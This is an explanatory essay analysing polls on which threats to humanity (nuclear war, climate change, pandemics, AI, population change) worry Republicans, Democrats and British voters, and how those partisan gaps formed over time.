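The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American foreign policy think tank, asked 3,242 adults in September 2023 which of five threats to humanity concerned them most. Nuclear war came first with 37%, followed by climate change (30%), a pandemic (16%) and AI (14%). Very few people chose the fifth threat, an asteroid. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey on a probability panel, so the sample is better than most in this field. El Baz and Park (2023), in *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad*, give these figures by party:

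| Most concerning threat to humanity | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 50% | 36% | 27% |
| Climate change | 9% | 29% | 50% |
| AI | 22% | 15% | 7% |

Half of Republicans chose nuclear war and half of Democrats chose climate change. AI was the second most common choice among Republicans, well ahead of climate change, while Democrats chose it far less often than climate change or nuclear war. The Council grouped people by the party they named first, so those who only lean toward a party counted as independents.

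The table's three rows account for 81% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats, which leaves 19% and 16% who chose either a pandemic or an asteroid. Asteroids worried few people in any party, so Republicans and Democrats probably chose pandemics at about the same rate.

Rethink Priorities (2023), an American research group, had asked a similar question that April. It recruited 2,444 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and adjusted the results to match the population. Respondents picked the single most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war was the most common choice at 42%, followed by climate change and then an asteroid. A pandemic was chosen by 8% and AI by 4%. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose nuclear war and far less likely to choose climate change, with independents in between. Among Republicans, 6% chose AI, compared with 3% of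 Democrats.

The two polls used different samples and wording, but for each of the three threats, both found the same party more likely to choose it. The share of people who put AI first differed between the polls. Rethink Priorities asked what was most likely to kill everyone, while the Chicago Council asked what concerned people most, and someone can be very concerned about AI without expecting it to cause extinction.

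### Polls that allow up to three answers

In August 2025, YouGov showed 1,128 American adult citizens a list of eleven possible causes of human extinction, including zombies and the death of the bees, and asked them to select up to three as the most likely (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It repeated the question six weeks later with 1,101 people (*The Rapture*, 2025). The table gives the main answers from both polls.

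| Likely cause of extinction | Democrats, August | Republicans, August | Democrats, September | Republicans, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 56% | 55% | 53% | 50% |
| Climate change | 56% | 12% | 59% | 11% |
| Pandemic | 35% | 19% | 31% | 17% |
| Asteroid | 19% | 25% | 25% | 27% |
| Religious apocalypse | 5% | 19% | 11% | 20% |
| AI | 12% | 18% | 9% | 9% |

Republicans chose nuclear war most often in both polls. Among Democrats, it tied with climate change in August and came second in September. In August, slightly more Republicans chose the death of the bees (13%) than climate change (12%). Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to choose a pandemic, although the parties had barely differed on pandemics in the Chicago Council's poll two years earlier.

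These results are evidence against the theory that conservatives are more sensitive to every threat. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to choose climate change or a pandemic, and no more likely to choose nuclear war. The results fit better with the revised theory that sensitivity depends on the type of threat.

Republicans led on AI in August, but in September independents were the group most likely to choose it, at 17%. Some Christians had predicted that the Rapture, in which believers are taken up to heaven, would happen on 23 September, and YouGov began interviewing two days later. The September questionnaire was about religion, and respondents answered questions about God, the Bible and the end of the world before the extinction question. Those questions may have changed what came to mind, since the share of Democrats who chose a religious apocalypse doubled. They may also have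 drawn attention away from AI.

### Which gaps could be due to chance

The August poll shows how easily a small partisan gap can mislead. It included 406 Democrats and 286 Republicans, but YouGov weights its respondents unequally, which makes the results less precise. Pollsters measure this loss with the design effect, which they estimate by squaring the standard deviation of the weights and adding one. YouGov reports a standard deviation of 0.851, so the design effect is 1 + 0.851², or about 1.72. Dividing by the design effect gives the equivalent of about 235 Democrats and 166 Republicans in a simple random sample.

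The margin of error on a gap between two groups is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' shares and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes after this adjustment. For AI, the Democrats contribute 0.12 × 0.88 / 235, or 0.00045, and the Republicans contribute 0.18 × 0.82 / 166, or 0.00089. The square root of the sum is 0.037, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7 points. The six-point Republican lead is therefore consistent with anything from a Democratic lead of one point to a Republican lead of 13.

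The same formula gives a margin of 8 points for climate change, where the 44-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The 16-point gap on pandemics has a margin of about 9 points, so it's probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The margin on nuclear war is 10 points, so either party could have a moderate lead despite the apparent tie.

Across the two YouGov polls, the average Republican lead on AI is 3 points, with a margin of error of about 5, so it is still too small to distinguish from zero. The average Democratic lead on pandemics is 15 points, with a margin of 6. Both polls use YouGov's opt-in panel, so they may share the same errors.

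The Chicago Council's poll gives stronger evidence about AI. El Baz and Park don't report how many Republicans and Democrats took part, but if each party made up 27% of the sample, as in Gallup's figures for 2025, the margin of error on the 15-point gap was only about 4 points. So Republicans were almost certainly more likely than Democrats to put AI first in 2023, but the 2025 polls don't show whether they still were.

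### Why the gap on nuclear war changes direction

In 2023, when Americans could give only one answer, Republicans were 23 points more likely than Democrats to choose nuclear war. In 2025, when they could give up to three, the parties tied. YouGov (2025) then asked 1,148 people between 30 October and 2 November 2025 how likely the United States was to get into a nuclear war within ten years. Among Democrats, 57% said it was likely, compared with 37% of Republicans.

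One explanation is crowding out, in which a group may rank a threat lower only because it fears something else more. Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to put climate change first, which leaves fewer of them to choose any other threat. Rethink Priorities saw signs of this in its April 2023 poll, where some of the Republicans who passed over climate change seemed to choose AI instead.

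The Chicago Council's figures allow a rough check. Leaving out everyone who chose climate change removes half of the Democrats and 9% of the Republicans. Among those who remain, 54% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans chose nuclear war, compared with 27% and 50% before. For AI, the shares become 14% and 24%, which narrows the gap from 15 points to 10. Democrats' greater tendency to choose climate change could therefore explain nearly all of the Republican lead on nuclear war, but only about a third of the lead on AI.

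This calculation assumes that Democrats who chose climate change would otherwise have split among the remaining threats in the same proportions as other Democrats, but they may not have. If people who put climate change first are especially worried about pandemics, for example, removing climate change from the list would have raised the Democratic figure for pandemics more than the one for nuclear war.

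Answers should crowd each other out less when people can choose up to three threats. In August 2025, Democrats chose about 2.2 on average and Republicans 2.0, so many people could have chosen another. More than half of Democrats chose climate change, and more than half chose nuclear war. We would expect this if the parties feared nuclear war about equally and the one-answer format had hidden that similarity.

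But both one-answer polls also took place in 2023, when Joe Biden was president, and both three-answer polls in 2025, under Donald Trump. Some Democrats may have become more afraid of nuclear war when Trump took control of the weapons. In the autumn 2025 poll, 88% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans had little or no confidence in his ability to make good decisions about nuclear weapons. Democrats were also more likely to say that the chance of nuclear war had grown over the past ten years (71% against 37%). A pollster could separate the effects of format and president by asking a random half of a sample for one answer and the other half for three.

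The president was the same during the tie in August and September 2025 and the Democratic lead a few weeks later, so the difference probably comes from what YouGov asked. The extinction question is relative, so a Republican who thinks all eleven causes are very unlikely can still choose nuclear war as the least unlikely. In the autumn, YouGov asked how likely a war involving the United States was, without mentioning extinction, and Republicans trusted the US president.

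Attitudes to nuclear weapons probably matter too. In the autumn poll, 54% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats said American nuclear weapons made them feel safer, while 31% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats approved of cutting the number of those weapons. The Republican answers fit solution aversion, but they fit trust in a Republican president just as well.

### Choosing a threat and believing in it

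The gap between choosing a threat and thinking it likely is just as wide for the other catastrophes. According to YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*, a quarter of Americans think climate change is likely to cause human extinction, but in September 2025, 35% chose it as one of the most likely causes. Unless opinion shifted sharply between the two polls, some of the people who chose climate change don't expect it to cause extinction.

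For AI, the difference runs the other way. In the same month as Rethink Priorities' one-answer poll, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about nine possible causes of extinction separately. It first asked how likely each was to end the human race, and then asked everyone who didn't call that cause impossible how concerned they were about it. These are the shares who were at least somewhat concerned:

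| Possible cause of extinction | Concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

AI came fifth, not far behind climate change, but only 4% chose it as the most likely cause in Rethink Priorities' poll. Many people who worry about AI evidently worry more about something else.

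A more recent poll shows how little this concern affects political priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, in May and June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So about 7% of the voters who expected extinction named AI as a top issue, compared with 6% of all voters. Some may think that extinction is far off or that politicians can't prevent it, and others may have given an opinion they had never thought much about.

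Whether a poll asks people to rate or rank threats may also affect which party looks more worried about AI. Republicans chose AI more often than Democrats in three of the four American ranking polls above and equally often in the other. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans rated themselves concerned that a technology would end humanity. The comparison is loose because that question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons. Opinion has also shifted, with concern about AI ending humanity rising among liberals but not conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

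### The same question in Britain

In January 2022, YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 adults in Britain the extinction question, and they could also choose up to three causes. YouGov grouped them by their vote in the 2019 general election, so the closest American comparison is between people in the August 2025 poll who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and those who voted for Donald Trump.

| Likely cause of extinction | Labour | Conservative | Harris | Trump |
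|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 47% | 44% | 59% | 53% |
| Climate change | 61% | 30% | 60% | 12% |
| Pandemic | 30% | 30% | 37% | 23% |
| AI | 6% | 10% | 14% | 18% |

Labour voters and Harris voters chose climate change at almost the same rate. The partisan gap was smaller in Britain (31 points) than in the United States (48 points) because Conservatives were two and a half times as likely as Trump voters to choose climate change.

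Pandemics did not divide British voters at all, possibly because a Conservative government had imposed the lockdowns and run the vaccination programme. Conservative voters would then have had less reason than American Republicans to associate alarm about Covid-19 with their opponents, which would fit the party cue explanation. The gap on the nuclear question was 3 points, well within the margin of error. YouGov finished the interviews a month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so British voters may understand the question differently now.

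The four-point Conservative lead on AI is barely outside the margin of error, but it is in the same direction as most of the American results. It may also have the same cause, since Conservatives who didn't choose climate change had more answers left for other threats. Labour voters were also more likely to choose the death of the bees (20% against 13%), while Conservatives were more likely to choose an asteroid (30% against 23%). YouGov separately asked whether extinction would more likely come from technology or from an environmental cause. Conservatives were more likely than Labour voters to say technology (31% against 22%), although in both groups most people with an opinion said environment.

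Conservative and Labour voters agreed more about what the government should do. YouGov asked whether it should develop contingency plans for each threat, and people could say yes to as many as they liked. Among Conservative voters, 78% wanted a plan for climate change, compared with 92% of Labour voters. The figures were 87% and 91% for a pandemic, 84% and 83% for nuclear war, and 39% and 43% for AI, where the difference could be due to chance. Voters who disagree strongly about which catastrophe to rank first may still support preparing for most of them. YouGov reports that support for an AI plan among all British adults rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in 2022, a bigger rise than for any other threat.

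### What lists leave out

Respondents who are given a list can see which answers the pollster considers reasonable. In *British public perception of existential risks* (2024), Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Britain to write down, without giving them a list, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They used an AI model to sort the answers into categories and checked its work by hand. After weighting, 58% of people mentioned climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI.

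The order was similar to that in YouGov's polls, but a smaller share of people named AI. Elsey and Moss compare their result with a 2023 YouGov poll in which 17% of British respondents chose AI from a list. The share was lower in the unprompted survey even though nearly everyone gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents chose about two on average. People may find the danger from AI plausible when someone mentions it but not think of it themselves. Elsey and Moss also suggest that some people may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly, and that seeing AI on a list reassures them that it is a reasonable answer.

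The unprompted survey found the familiar pattern that Labour and Liberal Democrat voters were more likely to mention climate change than supporters of the Conservatives or Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Reform voters tended to be the most likely to mention AI, which surprised Elsey and Moss because the party's manifesto had not raised concerns about it. They urge caution because Reform voters were much less likely to use one of their three answers on climate change, which may have left more room for AI. This problem remained without a list of risks to choose from, because people could still give only three answers. Elsey and Moss recommend asking voters to rate each risk separately to see whether Reform voters really are more worried about AI.

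Lists can also distort party gaps by leaving out a threat that mostly worries one side. In August 2025, 19% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats chose a religious apocalypse from YouGov's list. The Chicago Council's list had no such option, so a Republican who expected one had to choose something else, and may have chosen nuclear war. YouGov's nine-cause list also separated nuclear weapons from world war, though many people might regard them as the same event.

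The biggest omission is population change. Neither the Chicago Council's list of threats to humanity nor YouGov's extinction list includes falling birth rates, overpopulation or migration. The nine-cause poll came closest with "a global inability to have children", which 36% of Americans thought at least somewhat likely to end humanity. But that describes mass infertility, and people who worry about falling birth rates usually worry that couples are choosing to have few children. Elsey and Moss had categories for underpopulation and overpopulation, but report no party differences for either.

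The Chicago Council's 2023 survey suggests how much omitting immigration could matter. In a separate rating question about threats to the United States, 72% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats called large numbers of immigrants and refugees a critical threat. The 54-point gap was the survey's second largest, after the 66-point gap on climate change. Few of these Republicans probably think immigration could end the human race, so adding it to a list of extinction causes might change little. On a list of dangers to the country, it could well replace nuclear war as the Republicans' first choice.

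## How partisan gaps formed over climate, pandemics, nuclear war and population change

In 1998, Republicans and Democrats were equally worried about immigration, but they now disagree about it almost as much as they do about climate change. Polls that repeat the same question for years can show when a gap like this opened and which party's supporters moved. Knowing when it opened helps rule out explanations that depend on later events. Most of these polls question a new sample each time, so some of the movement comes from people changing parties rather than changing their minds.

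### Climate change: Republicans moved first, then Democrats

In 1997, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. The table tracks answers to that question and two others. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016) compiled the figures up to 2016 in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, and the last row comes from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

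| Year | Effects have begun: Republicans | Effects have begun: Democrats | Humans are the main cause: Republicans | Humans are the main cause: Democrats | News exaggerates: Republicans | News exaggerates: Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | – | – | 37% | 27% |
| 2001 | 49% | 61% | 53% | 70% | 41% | 20% |
| 2008 | 42% | 76% | 40% | 72% | 59% | 17% |
| 2010 | 29% | 70% | 31% | 68% | 72% | 25% |
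| 2016 | 41% | 75% | 43% | 84% | 59% | 12% |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 28% | 90% | 71% | 3% |

Gallup interviews only about 1,000 people each March, so a change of a few points from one year to the next means little, but the long-term changes are much too large to be chance. Between 2001 and 2010 the gap on human causes grew from 17 points to 37, as the Republican share fell by 22 points and the Democratic share fell by 2. From 2010 to 2026 the gap grew to 62 points, as the Democratic share rose by 22 and the Republican share fell by 3. The Republican share partly recovered in 2016, but the recovery didn't last.

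The partisan gap over the danger of climate change widened mostly because Democrats grew more concerned. In Chicago Council on Global Affairs surveys, 58% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans called climate change a critical threat to the United States in 2008. By 2023 the figures were 82% and 16%. El Baz and Park also attribute the widening mainly to Democrats, based on these figures. Pew Research Center's question about "major" threats shows a similar pattern, with Democrats rising from 61% in 2009 to 88% in 2020 and Republicans from 25% to 31%. But so few Republicans were alarmed at the start that their share had little room to fall. Their growing doubts are clearer in the questions about causes and news coverage, on which about half of them had once agreed with most Democrats.

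The partisan gap over climate change has stayed close to its 2023 peak. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Sound the Alarm over Corruption and Democratic Erosion* reports a gap of 55 points in 2024 and 63 in July 2025, when 77% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans saw a critical threat. If each party made up about 27% of the samples, the margin of error on the change between 2023 and 2025 is about 6 points, so the small decline since the peak may be due to chance. Gallup found in March 2026 that 6% of Republicans worried "a great deal" about climate change, a record low, compared with an average of 15% between 2009 and 2016. The average among Democrats rose from 49% in those years to 69% since 2017.

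In YouGov polls, the share of Republicans who expected climate change to do serious damage to the global economy fell from 48% in May 2025 to 29% in December, although the two polls offered different lists of outcomes. Young Republicans remain less sceptical than older Republicans, but their views are still much closer to those of older Republicans than to those of Democrats. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports that 31% of Republicans under 30 think climate change is harming Americans a great deal or quite a bit, compared with 15% of Republicans aged 50 and over and 68% of Democrats. Among Republicans under 30, 48% want the federal government to do more, compared with 87% of Democrats.

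### Why climate opinion followed party lines

Dunlap and colleagues trace the partisan split over climate change to the Republican Party's move to the right, especially its growing opposition to regulation. Fossil fuel companies, conservative think tanks and sympathetic media cast doubt on the science, and after Barack Obama's election in 2008 the conservative Tea Party movement campaigned against climate legislation. The split also appears in Congress, where the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores each member's votes from 0 to 100. Republicans once scored only a little below Democrats, but by 2015 they voted almost unanimously against the group's positions.

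Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, put more weight on the opposing party's influence. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014 and compared it with a computer analysis of news coverage. Changes in scepticism were associated with messages from party leaders in the news, particularly Democratic leaders. Merkley and Stecula argue that Republicans reacted against the issue after hearing prominent Democrats champion it. Political scientists call a signal from people one distrusts an out-group cue.

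In both accounts, politicians and activists led and the public followed. If conservative organisations created the doubt, it would have spread however Democrats had behaved, but if Democratic advocacy provoked it, the same message from other people might have done less harm. A correlation between news and polls can't easily separate these possibilities, because Democrats talk most about the climate when they are trying to pass a law, which is also when opponents campaign hardest. Merkley and Stecula added an experiment with 3,000 Americans to get better evidence of cause.

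The partisan split over climate began before Obama's presidency and the Tea Party. The share of Republicans who thought the news exaggerated global warming rose from 37% in 1997 to 59% in 2004. That rise also came before the best-known piece of Democratic advocacy, Al Gore's 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*. But Republicans could have started reacting against Democratic leaders well before the film, because Gore was vice president when the United States negotiated the Kyoto climate treaty in 1997.

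A comparison with evolution strengthens the case that political leaders influenced conservatives' doubts about climate change. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news closely were more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. A general distrust of science might explain why many conservatives doubt both, but it wouldn't by itself explain this difference. Doubts about evolution presumably come from religious upbringing rather than from what politicians say.

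Like following the news, education was associated with a wider partisan gap. Between 2001 and 2008, Democrats without a college degree were 15 points more likely than Republicans without one to think that the effects of warming had begun, while among graduates the gap was 30 points. From 2009 to 2016 the gaps were 29 and 45 points. The share of Republican graduates who thought so fell from 49% to 36%, a larger drop than among other Republicans. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) had found much the same in ten Gallup polls. Party cues and identity-protective cognition both predict a wider gap among informed people, so this evidence doesn't favor either explanation.

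The size of the gap also reflects American politics rather than conservatism in general. In spring 2025, about one in five American conservatives called climate change a major threat, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of global threats differ by party, age* (2025). That was the lowest share on the ideological right among the 16 high-income countries Pew surveyed.

Direct experience of bad weather has done little to close the gap. Dunlap and colleagues reviewed studies of people who had lived through floods, droughts, heatwaves or rising local temperatures. Some studies found a small increase in belief in climate change, some a small decrease and others no effect.

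### Pandemics: a split within months

Researchers were able to observe a partisan gap forming during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Americans See Spread of Disease as Top International Threat*, Poushter and Fagan (2020) report on a Pew telephone survey of 1,000 adults conducted between 3 and 29 March 2020. In it, 79% called the spread of infectious diseases a major threat to the country, up from about half in 2014. The news site MeriTalk gives Pew's figures by party as 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans, a difference that could easily be chance. The parties had also been about equally concerned in 2014 and 2016.

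Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats about the Ebola outbreak, which reached the United States in 2014, according to the Voter Study Group, a research collaboration. People who are easily disgusted worried more about Ebola, Zika and the coronavirus alike, so this personal tendency was stable while the partisan pattern changed between outbreaks.

The parties were far apart on Covid-19 by the time of the Chicago Council's main 2020 survey. The Lowy Institute's *Americans identification of critical threats*, which charts the Council's data, shows that 87% of Democrats, 60% of independents and 48% of Republicans considered it a critical threat. Covid-19 topped the Democrats' list, while Republicans put the rise of China first, at 67%.

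The partisan gap's jump from 5 points to 39 within a year exaggerates how fast it grew, because Pew asked about infectious diseases in general and the Council asked about Covid-19. A Republican could believe that epidemics are dangerous but that this one was overblown. Signs of disagreement about the new virus appeared early. The Pacific Research Institute's *Coronavirus and the Political Divide* cites a Wall Street Journal/NBC poll in which 79% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans expected the worst was still to come.

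Conservatives' lack of alarm about Covid-19 surprised psychologists, many of whom had expected them to fear disease more than liberals do. *Why Conservatives and Liberals Are Not Experiencing the Same Pandemic* (Conway, 2020) tested two explanations in three studies during the first months of the pandemic. One was that conservatives had seen less of the disease, because it hit liberal areas such as New York first. The other was that people's politics shaped what they wanted to believe. Conway measured participants' ideology, their contact with the disease and its effects, the policies they wanted and how threatening they found the virus. He then estimated how much of the link between ideology and fear each of the other factors accounted for.

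Contact with the disease explained little of the partisan gap in concern about the pandemic. People's policy preferences explained much more, especially whether they wanted the government to enforce social distancing, as solution aversion predicts. Conway argues that conservatives, who disliked such rules, had a motive to play down a danger that would justify them. Liberals who liked the rules had a motive to exaggerate it, and his data couldn't show which side distorted the danger more.

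The project grew to four studies over almost ten months, with more than 3,000 participants. *Why are conservatives less concerned about the coronavirus (COVID-19) than liberals?* (2021) also tested a third explanation, that conservatives heard and trusted different messages from partisan sources. Political motives again accounted for more of the gap than either messaging or experience.

This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because the method divides up a correlation and can't establish which attitude came first. Someone who finds a virus frightening has a good reason to want strict rules, so fear could shape policy views, whereas Conway proposes that policy views shape fear. Party leaders may also have taught people which rules to dislike, in which case some of the effect credited to motives began with their messaging.

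Comparisons across countries suggest that American politics played a part. *Politicization of COVID-19 health-protective behaviors in the United States* found that conservatism was linked to lower perceived risk and fewer precautions more strongly in the United States than abroad. *Trust in scientific information mediates associations between conservatism and coronavirus responses* reported three studies with 34,710 participants in total and found that conservatives' lower trust in scientific information helped explain their response to the virus in the United States but in few other countries. Dislike of government rules probably isn't enough to explain American conservatives' doubts about the virus, because conservatives elsewhere should then have doubted it about as much.

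*Of pathogens and party lines* found that socially conservative Democrats took more precautions than other Democrats, as older psychological research predicted, but it found no such link among Republicans. Social conservatives in both parties may have been inclined to caution, and Republican leaders and media may have cancelled out that inclination in their own party by questioning the severity of the outbreak.

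Although local exposure didn't cause the gap, Conway found that ideology made less difference among people whom Covid-19 had affected more. A researcher who had tracked opinion for about two years told Nautilus, a science magazine, that Republicans and Democrats who had suffered a lot, through illness in the family or a lost job, were similarly concerned and supported similar policies. Perhaps Covid-19 differs from extreme weather in this respect because people with a positive test know what made them ill, while flood victims can blame an ordinary storm.

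The partisan gap over infectious disease, which was absent in early 2020, has outlasted the Covid-19 emergency but has been shrinking. In March 2025, Democrats were 26 points more likely than Republicans to call the spread of infectious diseases a major threat. The gap was wider in 2022, and worry has fallen in both parties since then, so some of the narrowing comes from Democrats becoming less worried. A similar gap in YouGov's 2025 extinction polls suggests that the disagreement extends to future outbreaks.

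### Nuclear danger and the president in power

The partisan gap over North Korea's nuclear programme has been small, never exceeding 6 points in Chicago Council surveys since 2015. Concern in both parties has risen and fallen with events. The share of Republicans who called the programme a critical threat rose from 63% in 2016 to 80% in 2017, when North Korea tested long-range missiles, and the Democratic share rose from 64% to 76%. In 2018, after Donald Trump had met Kim Jong Un, the shares fell to 61% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats.

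Other adversaries divide the parties more consistently. Republicans have been more worried than Democrats about Iran's nuclear programme in every Council survey since 2010, by between 7 and 19 points. The widest gap (64% against 45%) was in July 2025, the month after American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Democrats are more worried about Russia, which has far more nuclear weapons than Iran could hope to build. Poushter and Fagan report that the parties' views of Russia mostly moved together until Trump's election in 2016 and have been far apart since. Which party is more afraid of nuclear weapons therefore depends on the country in question. When Pew asked in March 2020 about the spread of nuclear weapons in general, party differences were small, according to the health blog Health Populi.

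The party gap is larger when the question concerns what the United States itself might do. In autumn 2025, 77% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war. An American president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, so it is natural for people to worry more when they distrust the president. In September 2016, when Trump was a candidate, 89% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans had little or no confidence in his judgement about nuclear weapons. By 2025, Democratic distrust was almost unchanged, while Republican distrust had nearly disappeared.

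This looks like a president-in-power effect, in which people worry more about a danger when the other party holds the White House and less when their own party does. Unlike a party cue, it doesn't require a leader to say anything about the danger. Voters only have to decide whether they trust the people in charge to handle it.

The evidence on nuclear war is suggestive at best. YouGov found 69% of Americans concerned about experiencing nuclear war in March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, and 65% in 2025. These figures cover the whole public, so they can't show whether Republicans were more worried than Democrats while Joe Biden was president, as the effect predicts.

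Economic worries are a much better test because pollsters asked the same questions under both presidents. In 2022, under Biden, 62% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans told Pew that the condition of the global economy was a major threat. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Democrats were 18 points more likely than Republicans to say so. The Chicago Council found a larger shift between the parties in worry about a global downturn. From 2023 to July 2025, the share of Republicans who were worried fell from 59% to 35%, while the share of Democrats rose from 55% to 61%. Trump had announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, which would normally make people in both parties more nervous about trade.

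The partisan gap in concern about inflation reversed between 2024 and 2026. In May 2024, 80% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats called inflation a very big problem for the country. By April 2026, the figures were 55% and 74% (Pew Research Center, 2026). Over the same two years, Republican concern about the federal budget deficit dropped by 9 points, and Democratic concern rose sharply. Ideology can't explain these swings, because hardly anyone's basic values change that much in two years.

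The effect could have several causes. People may expect their own party to manage a problem better. Some may use the question to praise or criticise the president, whatever they privately expect to happen. The new government's policies may also change the danger, as supporters of Trump's border policy would say of immigration. Polls alone can't easily separate sincere fear from opinions of the president, and the difference matters to anyone who hopes that worried citizens will act.

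The effect of which party holds the presidency is weak or absent for the dangers that divide the parties most steadily. Between 12% and 23% of Republicans have called climate change a critical threat in every Chicago Council survey since 2008, under four presidencies. Democratic worry rose from 57% in 2016 to 78% in 2019, as the effect would predict under Trump, but then stayed near 80% for most of Biden's term. The partisan gap over disease also did not close when Biden took office in 2021. Fear of North Korea's weapons rose in both parties during Trump's first year. The president seems to matter most for dangers people see as part of the government's day-to-day job.

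### Population change: three fears with different politics

Of the three fears about population change, only immigration has a long record of polls by party. The Chicago Council has asked since 1998 whether "large numbers of immigrants and refugees" entering the country are a critical threat, and these are the results for selected years:

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
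| 1998 | 56% | 58% | −2 |
| 2002 | 58% | 62% | −4 |
| 2004 | 62% | 49% | 13 |
| 2010 | 62% | 41% | 21 |
| 2014 | 55% | 21% | 34 |
| 2016 | 67% | 27% | 40 |
| 2019 | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| 2023 | 72% | 18% | 54 |
| 2024 | 83% | 27% | 56 |
| 2025 | 68% | 14% | 54 |

Both parties polarised over the whole period, as El Baz and Park describe, but they moved at different times. From 1998 to 2014 the Democratic share fell by 37 points and the Republican share by 1. Republican worry then rose by 23 points in five years, while Democratic worry hardly changed. Since 1998, Democrats have moved by 44 points and Republicans by 12.

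This order of events limits how much of the gap Trump can have caused. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The American Political Environment Is Ripe for a New Foreign Policy Vision* attributes some of the polarisation to his "nativist rhetoric", and the timing of the Republican rise supports that. But the gap was already 34 points in 2014, a year before he launched his first successful presidential campaign. The earlier change may have happened partly because Democrats who wanted less immigration left the party.

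The cause of the decline between 2024 and 2025 is also unclear. The Council suggests that Republicans feel less threatened by immigration when Trump is in office and acting to reduce it, and the share of Republicans who were worried did fall by 15 points. But the share of Democrats who were worried fell by 13 points, and if the change depended on who was president, Democrats should have become more worried or stayed the same. The decline in both parties fits a response to events, such as fewer arrivals, at least as well. Trump was also president in 2019, when 78% of Republicans were worried.

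Democrats do worry about migration caused by climate change. YouGov found in December 2025 that 81% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans thought climate change was likely to displace large numbers of people from some parts of the world to others. Democrats tend to think of displaced people as victims of a catastrophe, while Republicans are more likely to see their arrival as the danger.

Falling birth rates have become a prominent concern on the American right. Elon Musk has called population collapse a greater risk to civilisation than global warming, and Vice President JD Vance has said he wants more babies born in the United States. Some conservatives connect the decline to the weakening of marriage and religion. People on the left worry too, usually about the cost of housing and childcare for those who would like larger families. Economists of various political views wonder how fewer workers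 will pay for more pensions. These different concerns may lead to different policies.

Fear of overpopulation is older, and environmentalists did much to spread it. Paul Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Harvests grew faster than Ehrlich expected, and famine on that scale didn't happen. Opposition to population growth was never purely left-wing. John Tanton, who led the campaign group Zero Population Growth in the mid-1970s, went on to found one of the main American organisations for reducing immigration. An environmentalist who thought the country had too many people could also favour closing the border.

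Some of the old worry about overpopulation may now take the form of worry about climate change. In YouGov's December poll, 24% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans said that climate change had made them reconsider decisions about having children. These respondents don't necessarily believe that the world has too many people, since they might simply not want a child to live through a disaster. But the gap suggests that the two parties will react differently to a call for more babies, with some people regarding a smaller family as a responsible choice and others regarding it as part of the problem.

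The long-running threat questions don't show when a partisan split over births or overpopulation formed, because neither topic was among the eleven threats in Pew's 2020 survey or the twelve in the Chicago Council's 2025 survey. The American survey of 73 fears mentioned earlier found more worry about overpopulation on the left, but only at one point in time. Conservative politicians are prominent in the debate over birth rates, but that is weak evidence about their voters, who may not share their alarm.

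### Early, late and unstable splits

Climate change split the parties first. In 1997 they already disagreed about news coverage of it, and by 2001 they also disagreed about its causes. The gap over immigration opened after 2002 and was wide by 2014. The gap over disease opened much faster, in 2020, and has narrowed since 2022, while the other two have stayed near their peaks. Fear of nuclear weapons has never had a stable partisan pattern. It depends on which country has the weapons, on recent events and probably on whether people trust the president.

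Values alone don't easily explain why the gaps formed at different times. Egalitarians and individualists didn't acquire new worldviews in the spring of 2020, and hierarchical voters presumably disliked disorder as much in 1998 as they do today. Values could still have determined which side each party took once leaders had linked a danger to a disputed remedy, such as carbon limits or lockdowns. The public doesn't associate North Korea's weapons with a comparable remedy, which may be why the parties still agree about them. If so, lasting gaps come from values and leaders together. A gap that opens because of who is president, like the one over inflation, can reverse at the next election.

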